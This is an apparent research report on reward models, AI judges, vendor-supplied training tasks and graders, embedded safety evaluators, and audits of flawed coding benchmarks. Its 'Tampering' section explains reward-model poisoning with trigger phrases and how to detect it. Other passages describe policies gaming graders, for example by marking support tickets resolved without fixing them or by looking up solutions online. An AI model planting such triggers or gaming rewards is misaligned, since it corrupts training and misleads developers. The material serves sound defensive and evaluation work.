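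It takes fewer resources to adapt a grader by retraining only a small part of it on the policy's own responses. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* with image-caption graders, each a probe on a vision-language model. The original probes had learned to prefer a real caption to one with a changed fact, such as a blue fence instead of a red one. The team then trained a new probe on 3,462 pairs of the policy's responses. Automatic checks had labelled one response in each pair right and the other wrong.

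When the new grader chose among 16 captions, the share that mentioned an object absent from the image was 5.1 percentage points lower than with the policy's default output. The original graders brought no improvement. But two of them scored higher on VL-RewardBench, a public test of picking the better response, with 66.9% and 68.2% against the new grader's 61.5%. A similar grader for generated images, also trained on the generator's own outputs, picked an image that satisfied the prompt 5.4 percentage points more often than random choice did (95% interval 0.5 to 10.3).

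The same check labelled the caption pairs and measured the improvement, which weakens the caption result. Better selection also did not clearly lead to better training. When the team trained the policy on pairs of its own captions, pairs with verified labels reduced false mentions no more than random pairs did. Still, the experiment supports Li and colleagues' practical advice to test how well a reward model picks the best of the responses from one's own policy.

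### Specialised judges or prompted general models

A laboratory can prompt a general model to act as a judge instead of adopting a specialised one. In independent comparisons, neither is consistently better.

Specialised judges seem to adapt poorly to new criteria. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested them on custom criteria, such as harm to a brand. On average, they did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size, with a basic prompt. Google's ShieldGemma models did about as well as random guessing, although they remain usable for their intended purpose of detecting unsafe content. General models can judge well without special training. In *SLMJury* (2026), verdicts from the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 matched the reference verdicts 89.6% of the time across eight benchmarks.

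*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) looks more favourable to specialised judges. It compares six of them with the general models they were built from, and finds that the extra training made most of them more robust. But users can usually choose a newer or larger general model than the one a specialised judge was built from. *JudgePanel* (2026) found no consistent advantage for specialised judges over general ones, though it also promotes its own judge.

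For mathematics, the choice between a specialised grader and a prompted general model depends partly on the budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both beat the best specialised grader by at least 7 points on Malik and colleagues' mathematics questions, but that grader has only 8 billion parameters and writes no text. When a reference answer is available, specialised training can make up for smaller size. CompassVerifier-32B, for example, matched the much larger gpt-oss-120b on the hard VerifyBench test. A trained verifier is therefore a sensible candidate for checking answers against a reference, while a prompted general model is the better starting point for criteria the laboratory has written itself.

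### Getting a usable score out

GRPO needs a score for every response, but some graders only compare two responses and pick the better one. Comparing every pair in a group of k responses takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for a group of four, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen.

Rubric-RM is an open reward model that uses a rubric to compare two responses. Xie and colleagues tested it as a possible judge for their own training runs, using pairs of responses to which GPT-4o had given different scores. Their program could not extract a preference from many of Rubric-RM's outputs.

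| Test set | Rubric-RM version | Readable outputs | Accuracy on readable outputs | Accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 4B | 62.7% | 51.3% | 32.2% |
| General prompts | 8B | 39.6% | 57.5% | 22.8% |
| Science questions | 4B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 48.7% |
| Science questions | 8B | 40.1% | 52.3% | 21.0% |

The last column counts an unreadable output as wrong. Xie and colleagues concluded that Rubric-RM could not serve as a direct reward for individual criteria in their pipeline. Their 1.7B probe ranked the same pairs correctly 92.4% and 88.8% of the time, but it was trained on GPT-4o's labels, which also served as the correct answers in this test. They had also adapted Rubric-RM to their own data, so it might fail less often in its developers' setup. Users can find such problems with little effort by running a few hundred examples through their own pipeline and counting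 the unreadable outputs.

Readable scores may still differ too little to be useful for training. Malik and colleagues found that general models asked to rate responses from 1 to 10 tended to give several responses to the same question the same rating, which can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. They also limited their PPO experiments to reward models with the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because combining two tokenizers is complicated to implement.

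### When the judge changes

The provider of a hosted judge can update or withdraw it at any time, whereas a downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how five version changes affected the scores given to 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each change moved the average score by 19 to 133 points. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered it by 133, and replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. During the study, the provider withdrew access to an older judge, Claude Sonnet 4, before it had scored the English essays.

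A uniform shift in a judge's scores would not affect GRPO, but it would change any benchmark score and any reward that depends on a fixed pass mark. Correlation with human scores does not reveal such a shift. All 12 of Sunkavalli's judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although the harshest gave scores 219 points lower on average than the most lenient.

A new version of a judge can also stop distinguishing good work from bad. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced 3.1, 93% of the scores took a single value. If a judge scored a policy's responses this way, all eight responses in a group would get that value at least 56% of the time, assuming independent scores, and those groups would provide no training signal for GRPO. The new version still wrote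 specific comments on each proposal and listed more defects for the flawed ones, so a developer reading its comments would probably not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and the collapse did not occur on a code-review task.

The ranking can change even when the average score barely does. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the average moved by only 0.11 standard deviations, but the new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. The membership of the top 30% changed by 39%. Some of this turnover is noise, because even an unchanged judge gives different scores on a second run. Beyond that noise, changing the version added 35 percentage points of turnover for Gemma, 14 for Mistral and 12 for Qwen.

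Sometimes the change comes from the software around the model. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge moved 24 of 75 answers out of one category when researchers rescored them a day later with the same prompt. This was probably because the command-line program they used to call the judge had updated itself and now added about 520 tokens before their prompt. They turned off automatic updates and, for comparisons that spanned the update, rescored samples on a single day.

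A newer version of a judge does not necessarily judge better, so a laboratory may have little reason to accept the disruption of switching. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust improvement in accuracy between successive hosted releases from MiniMax.

If a change is unavoidable, the laboratory can have both versions score a fixed set of examples first. For Sunkavalli's essays, 20 were enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, and the smallest shift needed about 100. Zhang and Yang propose a fuller check of about 200 judgements:

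- If the new scores bunch on one value or barely separate good examples from bad, do not use the new version.
- If the ranking changed more than it does when either version scores the examples twice, keep the old version or rescore everything with the new one.
- If only the general level moved, adjust the scores to the old scale.

They fixed the thresholds after seeing part of their data, so the procedure needs more testing. It correctly detected that GPT-5.5 was generally stricter than GPT-5.4. But even after the scale was adjusted, the two versions gave opposite pass-or-fail verdicts on 19% of proposals, down from 33%.

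A new version may also have been trained on different data. Zhang and Yang asked judges to name the paper a proposal came from. The newer Qwen model named the correct paper for 29% of proposals, and the older one for 12%. This suggests earlier exposure to the papers, although a model might also reconstruct a title from the proposal. Asking a judge whether it recognises an item is not enough, because Gemma 3 often reported recognising proposals whose source papers it could not name.

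Malik and colleagues saw signs of a related problem in reward models. Scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' models than for the models Malik's team had trained, possibly because some developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark. New, unpublished test items avoid both problems.

### Why nine judges can count as two

Using several judges protects against mistakes only if they make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench. For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The adjustment used for correlated responses to one problem also gives the effective number of votes:

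effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. On RewardBench ρ was 0.44, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99. Working backwards, two effective votes from nine judges imply a correlation of (9/2 − 1) / 8, or about 0.44. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would never exceed 1 / 0.44, or 2.3 effective votes.

The panel's majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5%. On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the panel had 2.18 effective votes, and its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of those questions are ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, but RewardBench, which has fixed answers, gave a similar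 result. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Correlated errors also make a second judge less useful for monitoring the first. Suppose each accepts 10% of wrong responses. If their errors are independent, both accept the same wrong response 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.44, this rises to 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 5%. The second judge then misses about half of the first one's false positives instead of a tenth.

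Using judges from different companies doesn't make their votes independent. On the sentence questions, the judges in each of the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel came from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest pair. A panel made up of the best judge from each of the seven developers gave only 1.93 effective votes. A laboratory would do better to measure the correlation between judges on its own labelled responses, which it can also use to find the best single judge.

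### Judges that favour their own family

Some judges give higher scores to responses from their own model family (models from the same developer's series). This bias is hard to measure because those responses may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews ways to separate bias from real differences in quality, such as using tasks with checkable answers.

*Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for quality and found that Claude and GPT judges tended to favour their own families, while Llama 3 8B gave its own responses lower scores. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, adjusts for how strict each judge is and how well each model behaves. Its judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were still modestly more lenient towards models from their own families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges preferred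 feedback from their own families 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than other judges did, while a Qwen judge preferred feedback from its own family 2.8 points less often.

Reward models show a similar bias. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight models' responses to 977 prompts. The reward models ranked responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did.

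A bias of this size could change which of two similarly scored policies ranks higher, especially if only one comes from the judge's model family. It should matter less in GRPO, because all the responses in a group come from the same policy and a bonus added equally to all of them cancels out. It could still affect training if some responses resemble the output of the judge's family more than others, since the policy would learn to imitate that style.

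### Tampering

Someone who supplies training data for a reward model can poison the model, for example by always marking the response that contains a certain phrase as the better one. The reward model then learns to score responses with that phrase highly but otherwise behaves normally. Experiments have shown that altering a small share of the comparisons can be enough, and that a policy trained against the reward model can pick up the planted behaviour. Nobody knows how many publicly released graders, if any, contain such a trigger.

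Crude tampering is easy to detect. Malik and colleagues reversed preferences in the training data of three reward models, which scored 42.0%, 21.9% and 6.1% on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. The worst of them lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. But a trigger that never appears in the test data would leave the test score unchanged. If the policy discovered the trigger during training, the trigger could spread through its responses, as the word "python" did in Egashira and colleagues' experiment.

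A buyer with the weights can compare the file's checksum with the one the developer published, but this only rules out an altered copy. If the developer has released the training data, the buyer can search it for phrases that appear much more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones. The buyer can also insert suspicious phrases into wrong responses and see whether the scores jump, though nobody can try every phrase. During training, the buyer should read the highest-scoring responses and look for wording that is suddenly becoming common.

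A trigger in the question is harder to notice than one in the response, because the policy does not write the question and the wording of its responses need not change. The trigger can affect training only if it appears in the training questions, so buying questions and a grader from the same source is riskier. Training a new reward model on data the laboratory has inspected gives the most control. A buyer of a hosted judge can test only its outputs, and the test results hold only until the provider changes the model.

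## How vendors make and sell graders

When a laboratory buys a task, it comes with a grader made by a subject expert, an engineer who builds the software and a reviewer who checks the result. The laboratory may never meet these people. Any of them can introduce an error into the reward, and the laboratory may not find out until it has trained a policy on that reward.

### From order to training run

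硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese news article on data vendors, gives the example of a manager who asks for help arranging to meet somebody in Shanghai next week but gives no further details. The policy has to search chats, emails and a calendar to find out whom the manager means and when to go, and then arrange the trip.

The laboratory first specifies the subject, the difficulty and often the software format it wants. A specification for the Shanghai task might omit whether the policy may spend money without asking. The vendor would then deliver what was ordered, and probably only the laboratory's own researchers would notice the omission.

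The vendor then recruits experts. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that laboratories use firms such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake to reach doctors, lawyers and finance professionals, typically on contracts of at least a quarter. An expert may know the field but not the software, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees worried that experts may let a language model do the work. A manager at the vendor would have to understand the work to notice either problem. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, lists missing domain experts among large laboratories' frustrations with vendors.

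The experts write the prompt, an expected solution and the criteria for the reward. Engineers build the environment, which for the Shanghai task means a working mailbox, calendar and booking system. A simple grader that only checked whether the policy sent an invitation would miss a wrong recipient or a missing attachment. Experts therefore break the request into rubric criteria, sometimes more than a hundred. If they forget a requirement, the policy can neglect it without losing reward.

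Auriel W describes a customer-support environment that gives a reward when a ticket's status changes from "open" to "resolved". The policy learns to click "resolve" even when the customer still has the problem. A reviewer would catch this by reading high-scoring attempts, but not by checking that a good solution passes.

Developers can partly automate the creation of coding tasks. Kourabi and Patel cite SWE-rebench, a public collection whose makers started with 450,000 proposed code changes and kept 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the human programmer's fix, every such test passed after it, and no other test broke. These checks show that a solution exists and that doing nothing earns no reward, but not that the tests reject wrong fixes or accept correct fixes that differ from the programmer's.

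Before delivery, the vendor reviews the tasks, partly through blind solves, in which a second expert attempts a task without seeing the answer. If the expert succeeds, the task is possible. Looking for ways to cheat takes longer. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned policies that search for the solution online or read the fix in later versions of a code repository. One founder said that a grader needs many rounds of revision before it resists such tricks.

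The review is also hard to scale. Another founder called maintaining quality the main bottleneck, because experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check. This difficulty limits one company's revenue. A vendor that is behind schedule can cut the review short, and the buyer sees the finished tasks but not how thoroughly the vendor checked them.

The environment may fail in new ways after delivery because the buyer runs many copies at once. Auriel W's main complaint is about this kind of unreliable software. In one of her examples, a simulated sales system under heavy load returns records that are several minutes out of date. The policy makes a sensible decision based on the old records, loses reward and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, the environment does not reset fully, so the policy gets credit or blame for something left over from an earlier attempt.

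A vendor that tests one copy at a time could miss both faults. Auriel W wants environments to stop with an error instead of continuing with bad data, and she wants laboratories to discard broken attempts before updating the model. If more than 5% of attempts fail because of the environment, she advises fixing it before looking for problems in the model.

The buyer can check a delivery by running the policy on every task and reading some of the attempts. Pass rates alone are not enough, because a task that the policy never solves may be difficult or impossible, and one that it nearly always solves may be easy or open to cheating. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), another Chinese article, says that buyers often just look through the data or try it on a very small model, and that one laboratory may praise a batch that another finds useless. Disputes about quality are hard to settle because a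 task has to suit the policy, so both laboratories may be right.

Training itself is the last chance to notice a fault, and by then the laboratory has paid for the tasks and the compute.

### What a task costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees gave broadly consistent prices:

| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
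| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract | $300,000–$500,000 in one account, often $1 million or more per quarter in another |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

The website figure comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Kourabi and Patel work. At these prices, a $400,000 contract would buy 200 to 2,000 tasks if it covered nothing else.

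Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that laboratories should pay more. They work at Mechanize, a vendor of carefully built software-engineering tasks, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. They estimate the compute for one task in one training run as

cost = tokens per response × price per token × responses per task

With 500,000 tokens per response, $15 per million tokens and 64 responses, using a task in one training run costs $480. They assume that a laboratory uses each task in five runs, for a lifetime cost of $2,400. They argue that it would make little sense to spend that much training on a task that cost $100 and teaches the model little.

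Each input is open to question. Erdil and colleagues projected a year of growth to get 500,000 tokens per response, up from an average of about 100,000 when they wrote. The $15 is xAI's customer price for Grok 4, so it measures the cost of compute only if the laboratory could otherwise have sold that compute at the same price. Erdil and colleagues attribute the 64 responses to DeepSeek-R1's training, but the DeepSeek team reports 16 per question for R1-Zero, which would reduce the lifetime cost to $600.

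The argument also depends on more expensive tasks being better. A bad task wastes more money when compute costs are high, but the laboratory could avoid that waste by checking cheap tasks and discarding the bad ones. If the policy learns nothing from 10% of tasks and each task uses $2,400 of compute, the waste averages $240 per task bought. A check that found all the bad tasks would then pay for itself at any price up to $240 per task. At $600 of compute per task, the limit would be $60. The check is worth more if the policy also learns something harmful from faulty tasks.

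### A market of a few large firms and many small ones

No published figure covers graders alone, because the large vendors sell labels, worked examples and tasks together. *Forbes* reported that Surge had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024. According to 硅星人, Surge's founder said the company had been profitable almost from the start. Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compare this figure with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research compute in 2026.

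Investors expect rapid growth. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) cites a July Bloomberg report that Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion, double its valuation of the previous October. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). Z Finance puts current budgets for advanced training data in China at one to two billion yuan, very roughly $140–280 million. UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, was reportedly in talks at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

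The rest of the market consists of small firms. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

Laboratories have good reasons to buy from these companies. Mercor says its network has more than five million experts, and no laboratory could keep specialists in every branch of law, medicine and finance on staff. A vendor can also sell the same task to several laboratories, which then share the cost of the experts, software and review. Each laboratory can therefore get a better-checked task for its money, though its competitors get the same one.

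Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. Besides lowering prices, using many vendors should make it harder for a policy to earn reward by repeating one trick, since a fault in one company's grader may not appear in another's. It also takes more management, and Kourabi and Patel believe this is why Anthropic makes vendors in most fields use a standard software format.

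A vendor can lose customers over concerns about secrecy. After Meta invested in Scale AI, several other labs mostly stopped using it so that Meta would not learn what data they wanted. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own data team to depend less on vendors.

### Volume now, quality later

A buyer can count tasks when they arrive, but may need to train a model on them for weeks to learn whether they are good. This gives the vendor a reason to spend less on checking them than the buyer would like.

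Suppose a vendor earns $1,000 per task and spends $200 checking each one with a blind solve and an attempt to cheat the grader. Skipping both checks on an order of 1,000 tasks saves the vendor $200,000. If 10% of the tasks are faulty, the laboratory has paid $100,000 for them and, by Mechanize's estimate, will spend another $240,000 on compute to train on them. The vendor loses nothing unless the laboratory traces the problem to the vendor and buys elsewhere.

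That threat is serious for a company with one to three customers if the customer can detect the fault. 硅星人 reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to run ablations, training with and without a vendor's data, and to blacklist vendors whose data is disorderly. An ablation measures what the buyer cares about, but it is slow, and a single pair of runs could easily miss a loss as small as the 1.5 points that Zhu and Kang found with 10% of labels wrong.

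In an extreme case described by Z Finance, a Beijing model developer ordered 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming for 5 million yuan, or 50 yuan (about $7) each. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan per item, and a second contractor passed it on at 12 to 15. The students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, or 3–6% of the original price. Because buyers usually check only 3–5% of a delivery, the contractors reportedly prepared the first 5% carefully and filled in the rest with scripts.

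This report remains unconfirmed. Z Finance credits the story to 硅星人, so it is not an independent source. Barber and Denain's interviewees also worry about contractors who use language models, but they do not describe such a chain of subcontractors. Outsiders also know little about the workers behind American models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of what developers disclose, scores OpenAI 0 for disclosing how its data workers are paid, where they live and what protections they have.

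The reported trick depends on the buyer reading the first items in the file. If the buyer picked 100 items at random, about 95 would be padding. By the rule for clean test results, a buyer who finds no faults in 60 random tasks can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the tasks are faulty, whether the vendor delivered 2,000 or 100,000. This works only if the reviewer can recognise a faulty task. To check a grader, the reviewer has to try to fool it as well as read it.

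### An experiment on paying for honest audits

The best experimental evidence on how payment affects an outside checker comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial at 473 industrial plants, conducted with the state's regulator. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the regulator.

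Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The rules already looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

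The researchers assigned about half the plants at random to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

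The engineers also made unannounced visits to some of the other plants to measure honesty under the old system. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

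The trial introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random, and an honest auditor couldn't afford to do the work if the fee were too low. The researchers also found some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay itself helped, and they caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

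A polluting plant wants a lenient auditor, but a laboratory buying training tasks wants a grader that works, because it loses money if the grader doesn't. Random assignment would therefore do little for the laboratory. It could still adopt the other changes by paying enough to cover a proper review, rechecking a random sample without warning, and linking part of the payment to the result.

Linking pay to accuracy is harder for graders than for pollution measurements. Engineers can repeat a chemical measurement to check it, but two experts may disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, and a vendor could then lose pay over a defensible judgement. The buyer could link pay only to clear faults, such as a grader accepting an empty response.

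Benchmarks and safety evaluations resemble Gujarat's old system more closely, because a developer may choose and pay the organisation that judges its model. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators. The Gujarat regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, so plants had a strong reason to care about an honest auditor's report.

### When the seller also keeps the score

Some vendors sell training data and also publish benchmarks. Mercor's experts write tasks and verifiers for labs, and the company runs the APEX benchmarks, which score models on professional work. UniPat has published two benchmarks, one with 106 tasks in 23 business programs.

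A vendor that sells training data may have good reason to make a benchmark as well, since writing a demanding test takes the same experts and software as writing a training task. But the vendor gains when models score badly on its benchmark, because low scores suggest that laboratories need more data. It also gains when a customer's score rises after the customer buys data.

Z Finance reports that some Chinese vendors exploit this position by making flawed benchmarks, then selling practice material from the same source to laboratories alarmed by their low scores. It describes ambiguous questions, verifiers that reject valid solutions, and long tasks stitched together from unrelated short ones. The article relies on unnamed insiders and a blog by the researcher Jinyan Su, so it does not establish how common the practice is. It gives no evidence that Mercor or UniPat behaves this way.

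Even an honest vendor's benchmark can overstate progress if the training tasks share its format, software and experts. A test similarly overstates progress when the grader used in training also marks it. A laboratory can check for this by testing the trained model on a benchmark from an organisation that supplied none of the training tasks. To judge a published score, readers would need to know whether the model's developer is a customer of the benchmark's vendor.

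### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The same question of independence arises when outside organisations assess a developer's models for safety. In late 2025, the developer had considerable control over what these assessors published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and never tied payment to the results. But it reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and its contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

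Anthropic and OpenAI both announced closer arrangements in autumn 2026 that let evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic gives "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

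A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor negotiated its own scope, and two have described their terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further details from Apollo.

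| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Models, training records and staff, within an agreed scope | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
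| Company's power over publication | No veto, but can require some redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of non-public information |
| Other limits | – | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff say | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

On these terms, METR has broader access at Anthropic than Apollo or Transluce has at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz agrees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

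Transluce has protected its independence in ways that do not depend on how much access OpenAI grants. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only compute, equipment and workspace. It will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee. But OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and Transluce cannot publish results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI keeps its most capable models internal, this ban could keep the most important findings from the public.

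An evaluator's right to publish its conclusions is less useful when the evidence stays secret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) examines METR's review of an August report in which Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. METR had read the private version, whose central estimate was just below two, and calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR said that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR was thus willing to correct the company in public, but Brinsa objects that readers got its verdict without most of the evidence.

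*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some staff from AI labs. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

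Refusing payment, as Transluce does, removes only one of the pressures that Gujarat's auditors faced. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back, so even an unpaid evaluator may have a reason to be lenient if it wants to keep its access. An outside body could reduce that pressure by assigning the evaluators and having a second team repeat a random sample of their work.

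## What audits of supplied graders have found

Auditors have found faults in a large share of the tasks in several widely used benchmarks, and smaller shares of wrong solutions in training data. Most auditors counted faulty tasks rather than wrong verdicts, so their results are not false positive or false negative rates. A task counts as faulty if its tests would reject some correct solution, even if the policy never writes that solution.

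### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench consists of real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of an issue and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), which hidden tests then grade. The programmer who originally fixed the issue wrote most of these tests to check that particular fix, so a different correct fix can fail them.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. Professional developers, 93 in total, screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

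Eighteen months later, OpenAI found many faults that the screening had missed. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every fault they found. Serious flaws affected the tests or descriptions of 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of them the tests required details of the original fix, and in 26 they checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, one test suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names, so a correct patch that uses another name fails before the tests check what it does.

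The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set of 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not review the other 362. Applying the 59.4% rate from the reviewed problems to the whole set would overestimate the share, since flawed problems are more common among those that a capable model keeps failing.

Passing a flawed test can also be a bad sign, because the model may have recalled details missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the name of a required parameter from the software's release history.

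### A vendor's benchmark and its repair

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built by Scale AI, but withdrew this advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

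Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared, so the estimate is accurate only if the filter missed little. Comparing it with the 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified doesn't show that the vendor did worse, because OpenAI screened every public task in SWE-Bench Pro but only 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

Scale AI then repaired the benchmark with Reflection, an AI developer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original set.

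| Main fault | Usual effect | Tasks repaired or discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions do not state | Rejects correct work | 141 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Rejects correct work | 15 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | Rejects correct work | 247 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Accepts wrong work | 34 |
| Instructions give away the solution | Makes the task too easy | 22 |
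| Miscellaneous | – | 21 |

The 66% overstates how many tasks gave wrong grades. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, such as a script that ran many unrelated tests. The miscellaneous changes fixed no confirmed fault. Excluding both groups leaves 236 tasks, or 32%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, although some of the 223 changes did correct wrong grades.

The repair took 23 engineers 404 hours, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the last round of automated audits had flagged. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them. Most of the rejected flags were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution. One audit had compared the instructions with the tests and the reference solution. A second examined failed attempts by strong models and found 39 faulty or suspect tasks that the first had missed.

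### Tests that accept wrong work

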